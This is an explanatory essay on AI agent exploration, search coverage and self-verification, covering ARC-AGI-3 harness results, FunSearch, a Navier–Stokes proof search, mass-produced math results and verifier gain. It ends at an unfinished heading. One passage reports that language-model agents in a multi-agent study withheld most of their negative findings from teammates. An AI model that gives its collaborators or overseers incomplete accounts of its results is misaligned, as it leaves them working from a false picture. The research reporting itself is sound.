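### Exploring before there is a task

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may not yet know what to improve. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a new environment agents discover in up to 100 steps when they have no task. The three environments were text simulations of a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game with hidden recipes.

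For each environment, the researchers listed checkpoints, such as places an agent can reach, important objects and things it can use. Checkpoint coverage is the share of these that the agent discovers. Unlike Redko and colleagues' measure, this is coverage in the ordinary sense, although it depends on someone writing the list in advance.

The researchers then gave each explorer's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and checked whether it completed more tasks with the notes than without.

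| Explorer | Checkpoint coverage | Change in tasks completed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Task training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards only completed tasks, raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 23.4% to 73.9%. It also reduced exploration, partly because trained agents often stopped sooner. Qwen2.5-7B explored for an average of about 50 steps before training and about 9 after. Stopping early doesn't fully explain the drop, because Qwen3-4B took more steps in the household after training and still covered slightly less.

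Notes from the small models, which explored poorly, lowered the success rate below what it was with no exploration, perhaps because the notes filled the prompt with fragments irrelevant to the task. When the researchers limited exploration in the household to ten steps, notes from a better explorer also lowered the success rate.

Agents can also be trained to explore. Ye and colleagues added one exploration run for every five task runs and rewarded exploration by checkpoint coverage. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 77.2% of tasks without exploring first and 79.5% when it explored first. In failed runs, agents trained this way had a repeated-action rate of 24.9%, compared with 63.4% after task training alone. They also recovered from 20.1% of their errors, while those given only task training recovered from none.

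The fall from 28.5% to 18.8% was measured in one model with 4 billion weights, so it may not hold for other agents. Claude Opus 4.5 found nearly nine tenths of the checkpoints with no special training from Ye and colleagues. But it missed the rest even though the simulated worlds were small, and it could not have identified the missing checkpoints without the researchers' list.

### Games with no instructions

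ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that tests exploration on a larger scale. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions at each step. It gets no explanation of what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. A player might have to discover that one shape is a key, that touching a tile changes the key's pattern, and that a door opens only for the right pattern.

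The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from first-time human players. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. This is a demanding standard, since OpenAI estimates from records of human play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The best model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. Six months later, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported very different scores for one model under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The table gives scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish.

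| Model, with month in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for the standard harness, from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Headlines in September quoted the 99.9% score, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the benchmark's own software gave 62.7%.

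GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. The reasoning traces of earlier models, by contrast, contained repeated states.

### Memory between moves

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action in a game. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also began deleting the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

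Suppose a model works out on move 10 that blue tiles reverse the controls, so it presses left to go right. If it doesn't write this rule down, on move 11 it sees only that it pressed left. It may have to rediscover the rule, or it may misread its own move as a mistake.

OpenAI changed two settings. The first kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The second, called compaction, summarised old history instead of deleting it when the record grew too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

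The results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. With the standard harness, its score rose as it reasoned more per move, from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards. Much of the extra effort in the standard harness probably went into repeating work the model had already done. More effort also reduced the cost of the standard test, from about $48,000 at medium to $26,000 at the maximum, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. Every test with preserved reasoning from medium effort upwards cost less than $20,000.

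The memory in these harnesses is the model's own reasoning, or a summary of it, rather than a list of every state and every untried action. This is enough for the model to keep a useful theory of the game, but an outside observer cannot use it to check which possibilities the model has tried, particularly because ARC Prize describes the preserved reasoning as opaque.

### A program that kept a map

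An exact record had already proved useful in a program with no language model. In 2025, before the full benchmark existed, ARC Prize ran a preview competition with a handful of games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the program, which was entered in that competition and needed no training or knowledge of what any game was about.

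The program drew a map as it played. Each distinct screen became a point on the map, and each action became an arrow to the screen that followed. In games that use clicks, a player can click on any of 4,096 cells, so the program divided the picture into coloured shapes and clicked the most noticeable ones first. When it ran out of promising actions on the current screen, it followed the shortest known route to a screen that still had some.

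This is a systematic search in the sense of the AABBCD example, because the program kept a running record of which actions it had tried and where untried ones remained. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels and came third, far ahead of agents built on the leading language models of the time. Those models contained much more knowledge than the program but kept no comparable record.

The method has limits. The number of screens can grow exponentially with the number of movable objects. Two identical screens may also represent different game states, for example if the game counts how often the player has knocked on a door. A move counter in the corner would make every screen look new unless the program ignored it.

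Brute-force search also takes a great many actions. The winner of the 2025 preview, StochasticGoose, also relied on brute force, although it searched only among actions that changed the picture. In an interview with the podcaster Tim Scarfe, its developer explains why it failed in 2026, after the organisers began to score efficiency.

### Model or harness?

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games are strong evidence that the harness matters, because the model's weights were the same in all three.

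| Harness | Score of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with preserved reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
| Schema, with the rules of the game as a program | 95.4% |

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, requires the model to decide what the objects in the game are and write the rules as a program that predicts the next screen. The harness checks these predictions against everything that has happened so far, and the model revises the program when they are wrong. The model can then plan by running the program, without using up real moves.

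Unlike the other two scores, Schema's benefits from second attempts. The model first played every game at a lower reasoning setting, and if it scored below 80, it played again at the maximum and kept the better result. Developers can also study the public games while they design a harness. ARC Prize showed how much this can matter by building a harness with as much human knowledge as it could, which scored 95.3% on the public games, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

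The evidence for crediting the model comes from comparisons that keep the harness simple. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the best score rose from 0.51% in March to 81.2% in November, which must be mostly due to better models. Memory and tools did little for some earlier agents. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, scored only 5.2% on the public games in May, although it had memory and could run code. Tufa Labs, a mid-year prize winner, credits its progress to better base models and the ability to process images. Its developers told ARC Prize that their hand-designed tools made the results worse.

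The credit can't be divided neatly between the model and the harness, because each limits what the other can achieve. Preserving a model's reasoning is useful only if some of it is worth keeping. A strong model can also do work that an earlier harness had to organise. GPT-6 Astra developed its own symbolic rules for the games, while Schema required weaker models to write such rules as programs. Elaborate harnesses may therefore matter less as models improve, but memory still matters a great deal, as shown by the gap of nearly 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra.

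The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by about 2 when the harnesses preserve reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize told OpenAI that a standard harness without company-specific settings makes the comparison fair. OpenAI replies, in effect, that nobody uses its models that way. Both points are reasonable. The standard score measures how well a model does with only its own notes, while the other better predicts what a customer will get from a product that preserves reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

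### Few moves do not mean full coverage

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that an agent can discover enough about an unfamiliar game to win it quickly. The agent may still not have discovered everything in the game, and the scoring discourages it from trying to.

Suppose a level has three doors, two of which lead to the exit. An agent guesses correctly that the red door will open, walks through it and finishes in 12 moves. It gets full marks without trying the others. A program that tests all three doors before leaving learns more about the level but gets a lower score. If the task had been to list every door that leads to the exit, the agent would have found only one of the two.

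Finding every security flaw in a program means testing even unpromising lines of attack, and continuing after one succeeds. The same agent might do this well if its instructions and its record of untried options supported it, but ARC-AGI-3 does not measure that.

The games are also easier to explore than many real settings. ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent real-world complexity. If an action always has the same result in a given state, one try is enough to learn that result. An intermittent software fault is more like machine B, where one uneventful try proves very little.

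## Finding a solution and ruling out the rest

When an agent in a game opens the right door, the game confirms the choice. An external checker can do the same in programming and mathematics, which makes unsystematic search far more useful.

Suppose a model writes a correct solution once in 100,000 attempts. A million attempts will contain about ten correct solutions, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. Without a checker, somebody would have to pick those ten out of the million. A perfect checker would do this automatically, so the other 999,990 attempts would only use computing time. It doesn't matter if many of them repeat each other or if all of them miss large parts of the solution space.

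The checker has to be very reliable, though. If it wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a thousand, it will pass about 1,000 wrong solutions along with the ten correct ones, and only 1% of the accepted solutions will be correct. Making more attempts doesn't raise that percentage, because the numbers of wrong and correct solutions grow together. The largest searches therefore rely on exact tests and proof checkers rather than a second language model, which accepts wrong answers much more often.

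### Generate, check, keep and vary

Google DeepMind's FunSearch made this method well known. It doesn't ask the model for a solution directly. It asks for a short program that builds one, and repeats four steps:

1. The software puts a few high-scoring programs into a prompt.
2. The model writes a new program based on them.
3. The checker runs the program and scores what it builds.
4. The software stores the program if its result is valid, and the cycle starts again.

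One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem, which asks for as many points as possible from a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, with three positions along each axis, the grid has 6,561 points. FunSearch found a set of 512, while the previous record was 496. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can confirm the result by checking 130,816 pairs. But that check does not show whether a set of 513 exists.

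AlphaEvolve, a 2025 successor, applies the same loop to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. Here too, checking the algebra confirms that the method works but doesn't rule out one that uses 47.

In both systems, ordinary software stores the candidates and selects which ones to show the model next. FunSearch also divides its programs into separate populations and occasionally replaces the weakest populations, so that a single idea doesn't dominate too early. The model supplies good variations but tends to repeat itself, and the software partly compensates for this.

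### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A much larger search took place in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to whoever settled whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and to verify it.

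The official problem has four versions. Proving version A or B requires showing that infinitely many flows, all with no outside force, always stay smooth. A single example of a flow that breaks down under a smooth force is enough to prove C or D. The agents proved C and D, but their example did not by itself settle A or B.

OpenAI's staff organised much of the search. They assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so between them the groups covered every version of the problem. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The account mentions no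 overall record of which approaches the agents had exhausted.

### What 4,000 problems show

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 open problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the 372 are about 9% of the total. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 6% of the problems it received.

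Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent, not from a large team. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues estimate this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. The 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 13 million tokens each, so a typical October result may have taken about as much writing as one of those agents did.

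According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof. Mathematicians have to read the rest to find mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of one sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean rejects proofs that depend on a sign error. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

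The 372 successes are much more informative alongside the number of problems tried, because a model could produce a long list of solutions by solving nearly every problem it received or by solving one in a thousand of a very large number. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that the tokens needed to find its ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. That figure covers only the problems the model solved, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of solving the next ten.

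The day after the October release, Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that outsiders knew neither the failure rate nor the procedure, such as whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly. The figure of 4,000 gives a failure rate. The objection about the procedure still applies, because OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results.

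A 9% success rate could mean that the model solves the same 372 problems every time and never solves the others, or that it has a 9% chance of solving each problem. With ten attempts at each problem, it would solve 372 in the first case and about 2,500 in the second. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Most of the published results took one prompt, so they don't show how many of the 3,628 failures would have succeeded on another try. A failure is therefore weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem, and no evidence that the problem has no solution.

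If a benchmark fixes the number of problems in advance, AI developers can't leave their systems' failures out of the count. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces one with 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each problem in Lean within a fixed budget.

### Does a hard find imply a systematic search?

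It is tempting to infer from these successes that agents now search systematically. The argument has four steps:

1. Agents have found solutions in spaces far too large for guesswork.
2. They must therefore have directed their search towards promising places.
3. An agent that directs its search well also keeps account of what it has covered.
4. So when such an agent finishes a search, it has left nothing out.

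Something must have steered the agents towards promising combinations of choices, because guesswork could not have produced these results. Suppose the Navier–Stokes proof had required only 20 decisions with ten options each, which is surely far too few. There would still be 10²⁰ possible combinations. Even if every one of the 130 billion tokens had been a complete attempt, the agents would have tried only about a billionth of those combinations.

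An agent can direct its search well without tracking what it has covered. Finding a solution proves only that the search reached one valid point. If an agent looking for security flaws submits a working attack, the checker confirms it whether the agent examined 5% of the program or all of it.

In the Navier–Stokes search, for example, OpenAI moved agents away from the other Millennium Prize problems because Navier–Stokes looked more promising, not because those agents had run out of ideas. This made sense for finding one major result, but it would not work for a search that had to be complete.

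A defender of the agents could accept all this but argue that directed search in so large a space is still strong evidence against mere recall. The model's training data could not have contained finished solutions to problems that nobody had solved. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist reacting to the October release in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to find many uses for the papers' "clever new ideas" once they understand them.

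The reply is right if recall means repeating a known answer, but a model can still rely heavily on prior knowledge. The benchmark paper *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that a model can't have memorised the exact result of an open problem, but that a solution won't necessarily contain a significant new idea.

For Navier–Stokes, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built singular flows by combining an infinite sequence of individually well-behaved layers, but the combined layers could require a force that was not smooth. The agents apparently found a sequence for which the force stayed smooth. The agents also had access to a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from other mathematicians' work with its products helped improve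 the model.

The agents seem to have started from a known method and searched for a missing piece that nobody had published, which takes considerably more than recall. This still doesn't support the claim about coverage, because an intelligent search can leave most of the space unexplored. Agents with good judgement about where to look may even be more likely to miss solutions in unlikely places.

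### Proving that nothing is left

A search can establish that no solution exists by finding a proof. A checker can accept or reject that one proof, even though it covers the whole solution space. For example, the letters of AAAABC can't be rearranged to keep the As apart, because four As need at least three other letters between them and there are only two. Anyone can check this argument without knowing how it was found.

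Many of the October results are of this kind. Leech and colleagues count only 21% of them as counterexamples, while most are general proofs. The agents may have searched unsystematically, skipping some approaches and repeating others, but a valid proof covers every case regardless of how it was found.

Most everyday questions can't be settled by such an elegant argument, but an agent can often write a program to check every case. Suppose that Ann and Ben, like Cleo, can't work on Wednesday in the nurses' roster. There are only six ways to assign the three nurses to three days, one per day, so a program can try them all and report that none works.

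This method can mislead because a faulty program may also report that no solution exists. If its loop skips the last day, or a shortcut discards valid rosters, the output looks the same as a correct negative result. Wang and colleagues found such shortcuts in about 16% of the self-designed searches when the prompt asked for efficiency. For a small problem, a plain loop over every case is safer and easier to read than a clever search.

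For larger problems, an agent can pass the rules to a solver that produces a proof when it finds no solution. A SAT solver, for example, works with statements that are either true or false. Let A, B and C mean that Ann, Ben or Cleo works on Wednesday. The rules for that day are:

- A or B or C
- not A
- not B
- not C

The solver can combine the first two rules to get "B or C", because somebody has to work and it isn't Ann. Adding "not B" leaves C, and adding "not C" leaves nothing, which is a contradiction, so no roster can satisfy all the rules.

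Each step uses a rule called resolution, which derives "X or Y" from "P or X" and "not P or Y", where P is any statement. A separate program can check every step without knowing how the solver chose it, so a bug in the solver cannot make an invalid proof pass. The 200-terabyte Pythagorean triples proof is an extreme example.

A solver may also run out of time before it finds a solution or proves that none exists. The result is then "unknown", and an agent has no basis for reporting that there is no solution.

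### Translating the question

A proof checker confirms the answer to the problem as coded, which may differ from the problem the user described. Suppose Ann only prefers not to work on Wednesday, but the agent codes this as a ban. The solver will prove that no valid roster exists, and the checker will accept the proof, even though the roster with Ben on Monday, Cleo on Tuesday and Ann on Wednesday satisfies every actual rule.

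Mistakes of this kind do more harm when the answer is that no solution exists. If the code omits a rule, the solver may return a roster that breaks it, but the user can catch the error by comparing the roster with the original request. If the code adds a rule or makes one too strict, it can exclude every valid roster, and the user then has nothing to inspect.

One safeguard is to test the code on a case with a known answer. With the original rules, the nurses' program should find exactly four rosters. If it finds three, the translation or the search is wrong. A second person or program can translate the request separately and compare the results, although both translators may misread the same ambiguous sentence.

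The same problem arises in mathematics. Quanta Magazine points out that people still have to confirm that a theorem in Lean is logically equivalent to the one mathematicians wanted to prove. Reading the statement and its definitions takes far less work than checking the proof by hand, but people have to do it for every theorem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems four days after the October release.

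The Erdős benchmark reduces this risk by giving the model a statement already written in Lean. The model must prove that statement or its negation, so it can't switch to an easier version or introduce a mistake into the statement. The statement may still contain a mistake made by the people who wrote it.

For an agent looking for defects in a codebase, the hardest part is often translating the goal into a statement that a checker can evaluate. A checker can sometimes prove that no calculation divides by zero, or that no user reaches a private page without a password. But it cannot evaluate "this program has no defects" until somebody specifies what counts as a defect, and proving that two kinds of defect are absent does not rule out a third.

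### Do more agents cover more?

Adding agents increases coverage if they look in different places. Ten agents that each miss a random 30 of the 180 orderings of AABBCD will together miss almost none, but if all ten skip the orderings that begin with D, they will miss the same 30. Different models often give similar answers, so users can't assume that their omissions are random.

Agents could reduce the overlap by exchanging information, but they first have to choose whom to ask. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice as a bandit problem. An agent delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent could see the results so far. Across 30 runs, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 mostly settled on one peer in the first few rounds and stayed with it, and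 in many runs that was the worse peer.

This test on its own is weak evidence of harm. Using the worse peer all 50 times reduces the number of correct answers by only five on average. The difference between the peers is also hard to detect, because after 25 questions to each, the worse one would have an equal or better record more than a quarter of the time.

A second experiment is more relevant to coverage. Choi and colleagues took questions that came with ten passages, only two of them relevant, and distributed the passages among ten Qwen2.5-7B agents. Each agent could consult one peer per round for five rounds. The holders of the relevant passages changed from question to question, so agents had little reason to stay with one peer. They often stayed anyway, even though the prompt asked them to balance exploration and exploitation, and they did worse than agents that chose peers at random.

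In a mixed group answering science questions, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Choi and colleagues then had an algorithm choose the peers, based on how useful it estimated each would be plus a bonus for uncertainty, as in Bayesian optimisation. This spread the choices more widely and improved the results in both kinds of group. The agents in the passage experiment were small and GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may choose better. But the comparison with random choice shows that an agent's own judgement can make a group explore less.

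Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* that the value of communication between agents depends on the task. When agents are guessing a password, a wrong guess gives no information about other guesses, so adding agents helps but messages only prevent repeats. When each step needs the result of the previous one, adding agents doesn't help. Messages help most when the candidate solutions share parts. For example, if one agent shows that a certain setting does not cause a fault, the others can discard every explanation that includes that setting.

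Zheng and colleagues model this as a race between new wrong candidates and the evidence against them. In a simplified version, each wrong candidate turns into *b* new ones per round, and each report from another agent eliminates a given candidate with probability *q*. With reports from *d* agents, the number of wrong candidates changes each round by a factor of about

b × (1 − q)^d

If *b* is 2 and *q* is 10%, the factor is 1.06 with reports from six agents, so the number of wrong candidates slowly grows. With a seventh report, the factor drops to 0.96 and the number gradually shrinks toward zero.

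The researchers tested groups of 40 agents on three tasks, including finding the combination of settings that caused a fault in aircraft collision-avoidance software. Simple rule-based programs behaved much as the theory predicted. Language models came fairly close to the predictions when the harness shared every result automatically, but they often needed more contacts when they chose what to report. On the aircraft task, Qwen3.5-9B went from needing about 13 contacts to 29.

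One reason is that agents withheld negative results. When the prompt allowed this, the Qwen3.5-9B agents working as a team disclosed only 36% of their negative findings across the three tasks, while GPT-6 Luna disclosed 84%. Without these findings, other agents keep working on explanations the group could have ruled out.

As GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort increased, its agents also converged on the tests that looked most informative. The average number of distinct hypotheses they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 on the aircraft task and from 14.2 to 8.8 on a physics task. Individual agents were still at least as likely to find the one correct answer, but the narrower search is a disadvantage for someone who wants every solution.

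These experiments suggest that agents should not be left to divide the work themselves. In the Navier–Stokes search, OpenAI's staff assigned the versions of the problem and encouraged different approaches, but without a comparison run nobody can tell how much this contributed. Software can go further by giving each agent its own region of the search space, recording which regions are finished and sending every negative result to the agents that can use it. The Pythagorean triples proof divided its search space in much this way. A codebase is harder to divide because some defects arise only when two files interact, and assigning every file to an agent can still miss them.

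## Self-verification

Tests and proof checkers cover only part of what people ask agents to do. They cannot grade a research plan, a diagnosis or a claim that a codebase has no more defects, so people often ask a language model to grade these instead.

"Verified" can mean several things. An agent can run a short program that compares the nurses' roster with the rules, ask a second model whether the roster is valid, or have the model that wrote the roster reread it, which is self-verification. The program's verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the roster. A model's verdict is also predicted text, and whatever caused a mistake in the roster may also cause the model to miss it.

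Agents often mix these methods, for example by writing a test and then running it. The test gives an exact result, but the model still chose what to test.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The argument for self-verification is that many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Solving a Sudoku may take a long search, but checking a finished one only requires confirming that no digit repeats in any row, column or box and that the printed digits are unchanged. In 3SAT, the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is satisfied. Fifty variables allow more than 10¹⁵ combinations, but checking one combination only requires reading through the list once. A model that is better at checking answers to such problems than at finding them could improve its results by rejecting its own wrong answers.

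For other questions, checking an answer is no easier than finding it. Checking that Canberra is the capital of Australia takes the same knowledge as naming the capital. Checking that a list is complete, or that a design is the best possible, can take as much work as the original search.

Even for Sudoku, the claim that checking is easier than solving is about the number of steps a computer needs when it makes no mistakes. A language model may not follow those steps, and may instead give the verdict that usually follows a tidy-looking grid. If it does work through the 27 rows, columns and boxes in writing and gets each one right 99% of the time, it will check all 27 correctly only 76% of the time. Solving can be easier than checking, because a model may remember the answer to a familiar problem but still have to work through the check. A model that misread the question while solving it will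 also probably misread it again while checking.

The evidence is mixed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* used word-list tests and found that models were better at judging single items than at listing every item that satisfied a rule. Kambhampati's group found that models were no better at verifying plans than at producing them.

### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) proposes verifier gain as a measure of how much a verifier, a model that judges answers, helps. Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct.

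Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right answers, which is 57. If the verifier also accepts 60% of the 40 wrong answers, which is 24, then 57 of the 81 accepted answers (70%) are correct, a gain of 10 points over the solver alone. If it accepts only 10% of the wrong answers, which is 4, then 57 of the 61 accepted answers (93%) are correct, a gain of 33 points.

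Let *a* be the solver's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts. The definition then works out to

gain = a(1 − a)(t − f) / (at + (1 − a)f)

The denominator is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. The gain is zero when *t* equals *f*, as it does for a verifier that accepts everything. If the solver is right 90% of the time, that verifier still gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, so a verifier's accuracy can be misleading.

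The formula also shows that the gain depends on the solver. The table keeps *t* at 95%.

| Solver's accuracy | Gain if the verifier accepts 60% of wrong answers | Gain if it accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 41 points |
| 60% | 10 points | 33 points |
| 90% | 3 points | 9 points |

Lu, Teehan and colleagues also use verifier gain to predict how much a solver improves when it keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. They tested this on 144 solver-verifier pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem. The prediction matched the actual improvement more closely after ten attempts than after three.

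The prediction is too optimistic when some problems are much harder than others. If the solver always gets the same 60 problems right and fails the other 40, retrying produces no new correct answers, and a system that retries until something passes will still get only 60% right. The verifier is still useful to someone who can leave problems unanswered. In the better of the two cases above, that person would get 61 answers, 93% of them correct, and would know that the other 39 problems need attention.

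### Same model, same family, different family

Lu, Teehan and colleagues used 37 open models in their main study, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, which are groups of related models of different sizes. The researchers counted base models as separate families, for a total of seven. Base models have not had the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and reason at length.

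The nine benchmarks were Sudoku, 3SAT, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems, and four sets of questions on common sense, science and other subjects. Each verifier received a problem and a solver's answer, reasoned in writing, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". The table summarises the results for the 21 models that received the later training.

| Who checks the answer | Wrong answers accepted, as the verifier gets better at solving | Verifier gain |
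|---|---|---|
| The same model | More | Smallest, and no larger for better solvers |
| Another model in the family | More | Slightly larger |
| A model from a different family | Slightly fewer | Largest |

Better solvers generally gave more accurate verdicts on their own answers, but this alone doesn't show that they can be trusted to check themselves. A better solver has more right answers to approve, so its accuracy as a verifier can rise even while it approves a larger share of its wrong answers.

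The researchers suspected that models favour solutions that resemble their own. They converted solutions from 12 models into lists of numbers that represent each solution's meaning, then used these to measure how similar each pair of models was. The more similar the solver and the verifier were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Among models from different families, the gain from verification also fell as similarity rose.

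Reasoning training improved the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy at solving problems by 8.2% on average and the Qwen3 models' by 35.4%. It also made both groups more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but better at checking answers from other model families.

Bias toward familiar reasoning probably explains some of this, but solver strength confounds the comparison. When a strong model checks models from other families, most of them are weaker than it is. Weaker solvers have more room for improvement, and their mistakes may be easier to spot. If a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 23 points for a solver that is right 60% of the time, but by only 7 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Two strong models may also write similar solutions because both are usually right.

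The increase in the share of wrong answers accepted is better evidence of a blind spot, because that share doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong. But it could also increase because a strong model's remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle ones that any verifier would struggle with. A cleaner test would give one model's wrong answers to that model and to other equally strong models, and compare how many each accepts.

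Gains also varied by task. They were larger for Sudoku, 3SAT and the mathematics problems than for questions that depend on recalling facts, as the argument about easy checking predicts. Matrix multiplication was among the tasks with smaller gains. Mathematicians have known a quick check for matrix products since the 1970s, although Lu, Teehan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the lack of one. To check whether A × B = C, one multiplies a random column of numbers by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. For 10 × 10 matrices, this takes 300 multiplications instead of the 1,000 needed to recompute the product in the usual way, and it will almost certainly expose a wrong answer. So a quick check may exist without helping, if the model doesn't use it.

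### Why strong models gain so little

Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the strongest solvers in the study, and they gained almost nothing from self-verification. Lu, Teehan and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which did gain something from self-verification.

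Suppose a model's first drafts contain 40 mistakes per 100 problems, and its method of checking catches half of them. If it checks only when asked, a separate review will find 20 mistakes. If it checks and corrects as it works, it will already have fixed those 20, and a separate review by the same method will find very few of the remaining 20, because they are the ones that method misses.

On this explanation, a model can be good at checking and still show only a small gain, because its accuracy as a solver already includes the benefit. But a user who asks "Are you sure?" and hears "yes" still learns very little.

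The evidence for this explanation is indirect. A model may write "wait" without then checking anything. The study compares only four model families, and the two that seem to check themselves are also more accurate, so they have less to gain from a separate review. A direct test would be to prevent a model from checking its work while it solves a problem, then measure whether a separate review helps.

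The study's length limit may also have affected the results. The researchers capped each output at 8,192 tokens and discarded those without a final answer. Reasoning models often need more than that on hard problems, so the discarded outputs probably included many of the most difficult cases. The models were also much smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026, which may be better or worse at checking their own work.

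### Finding the mistake

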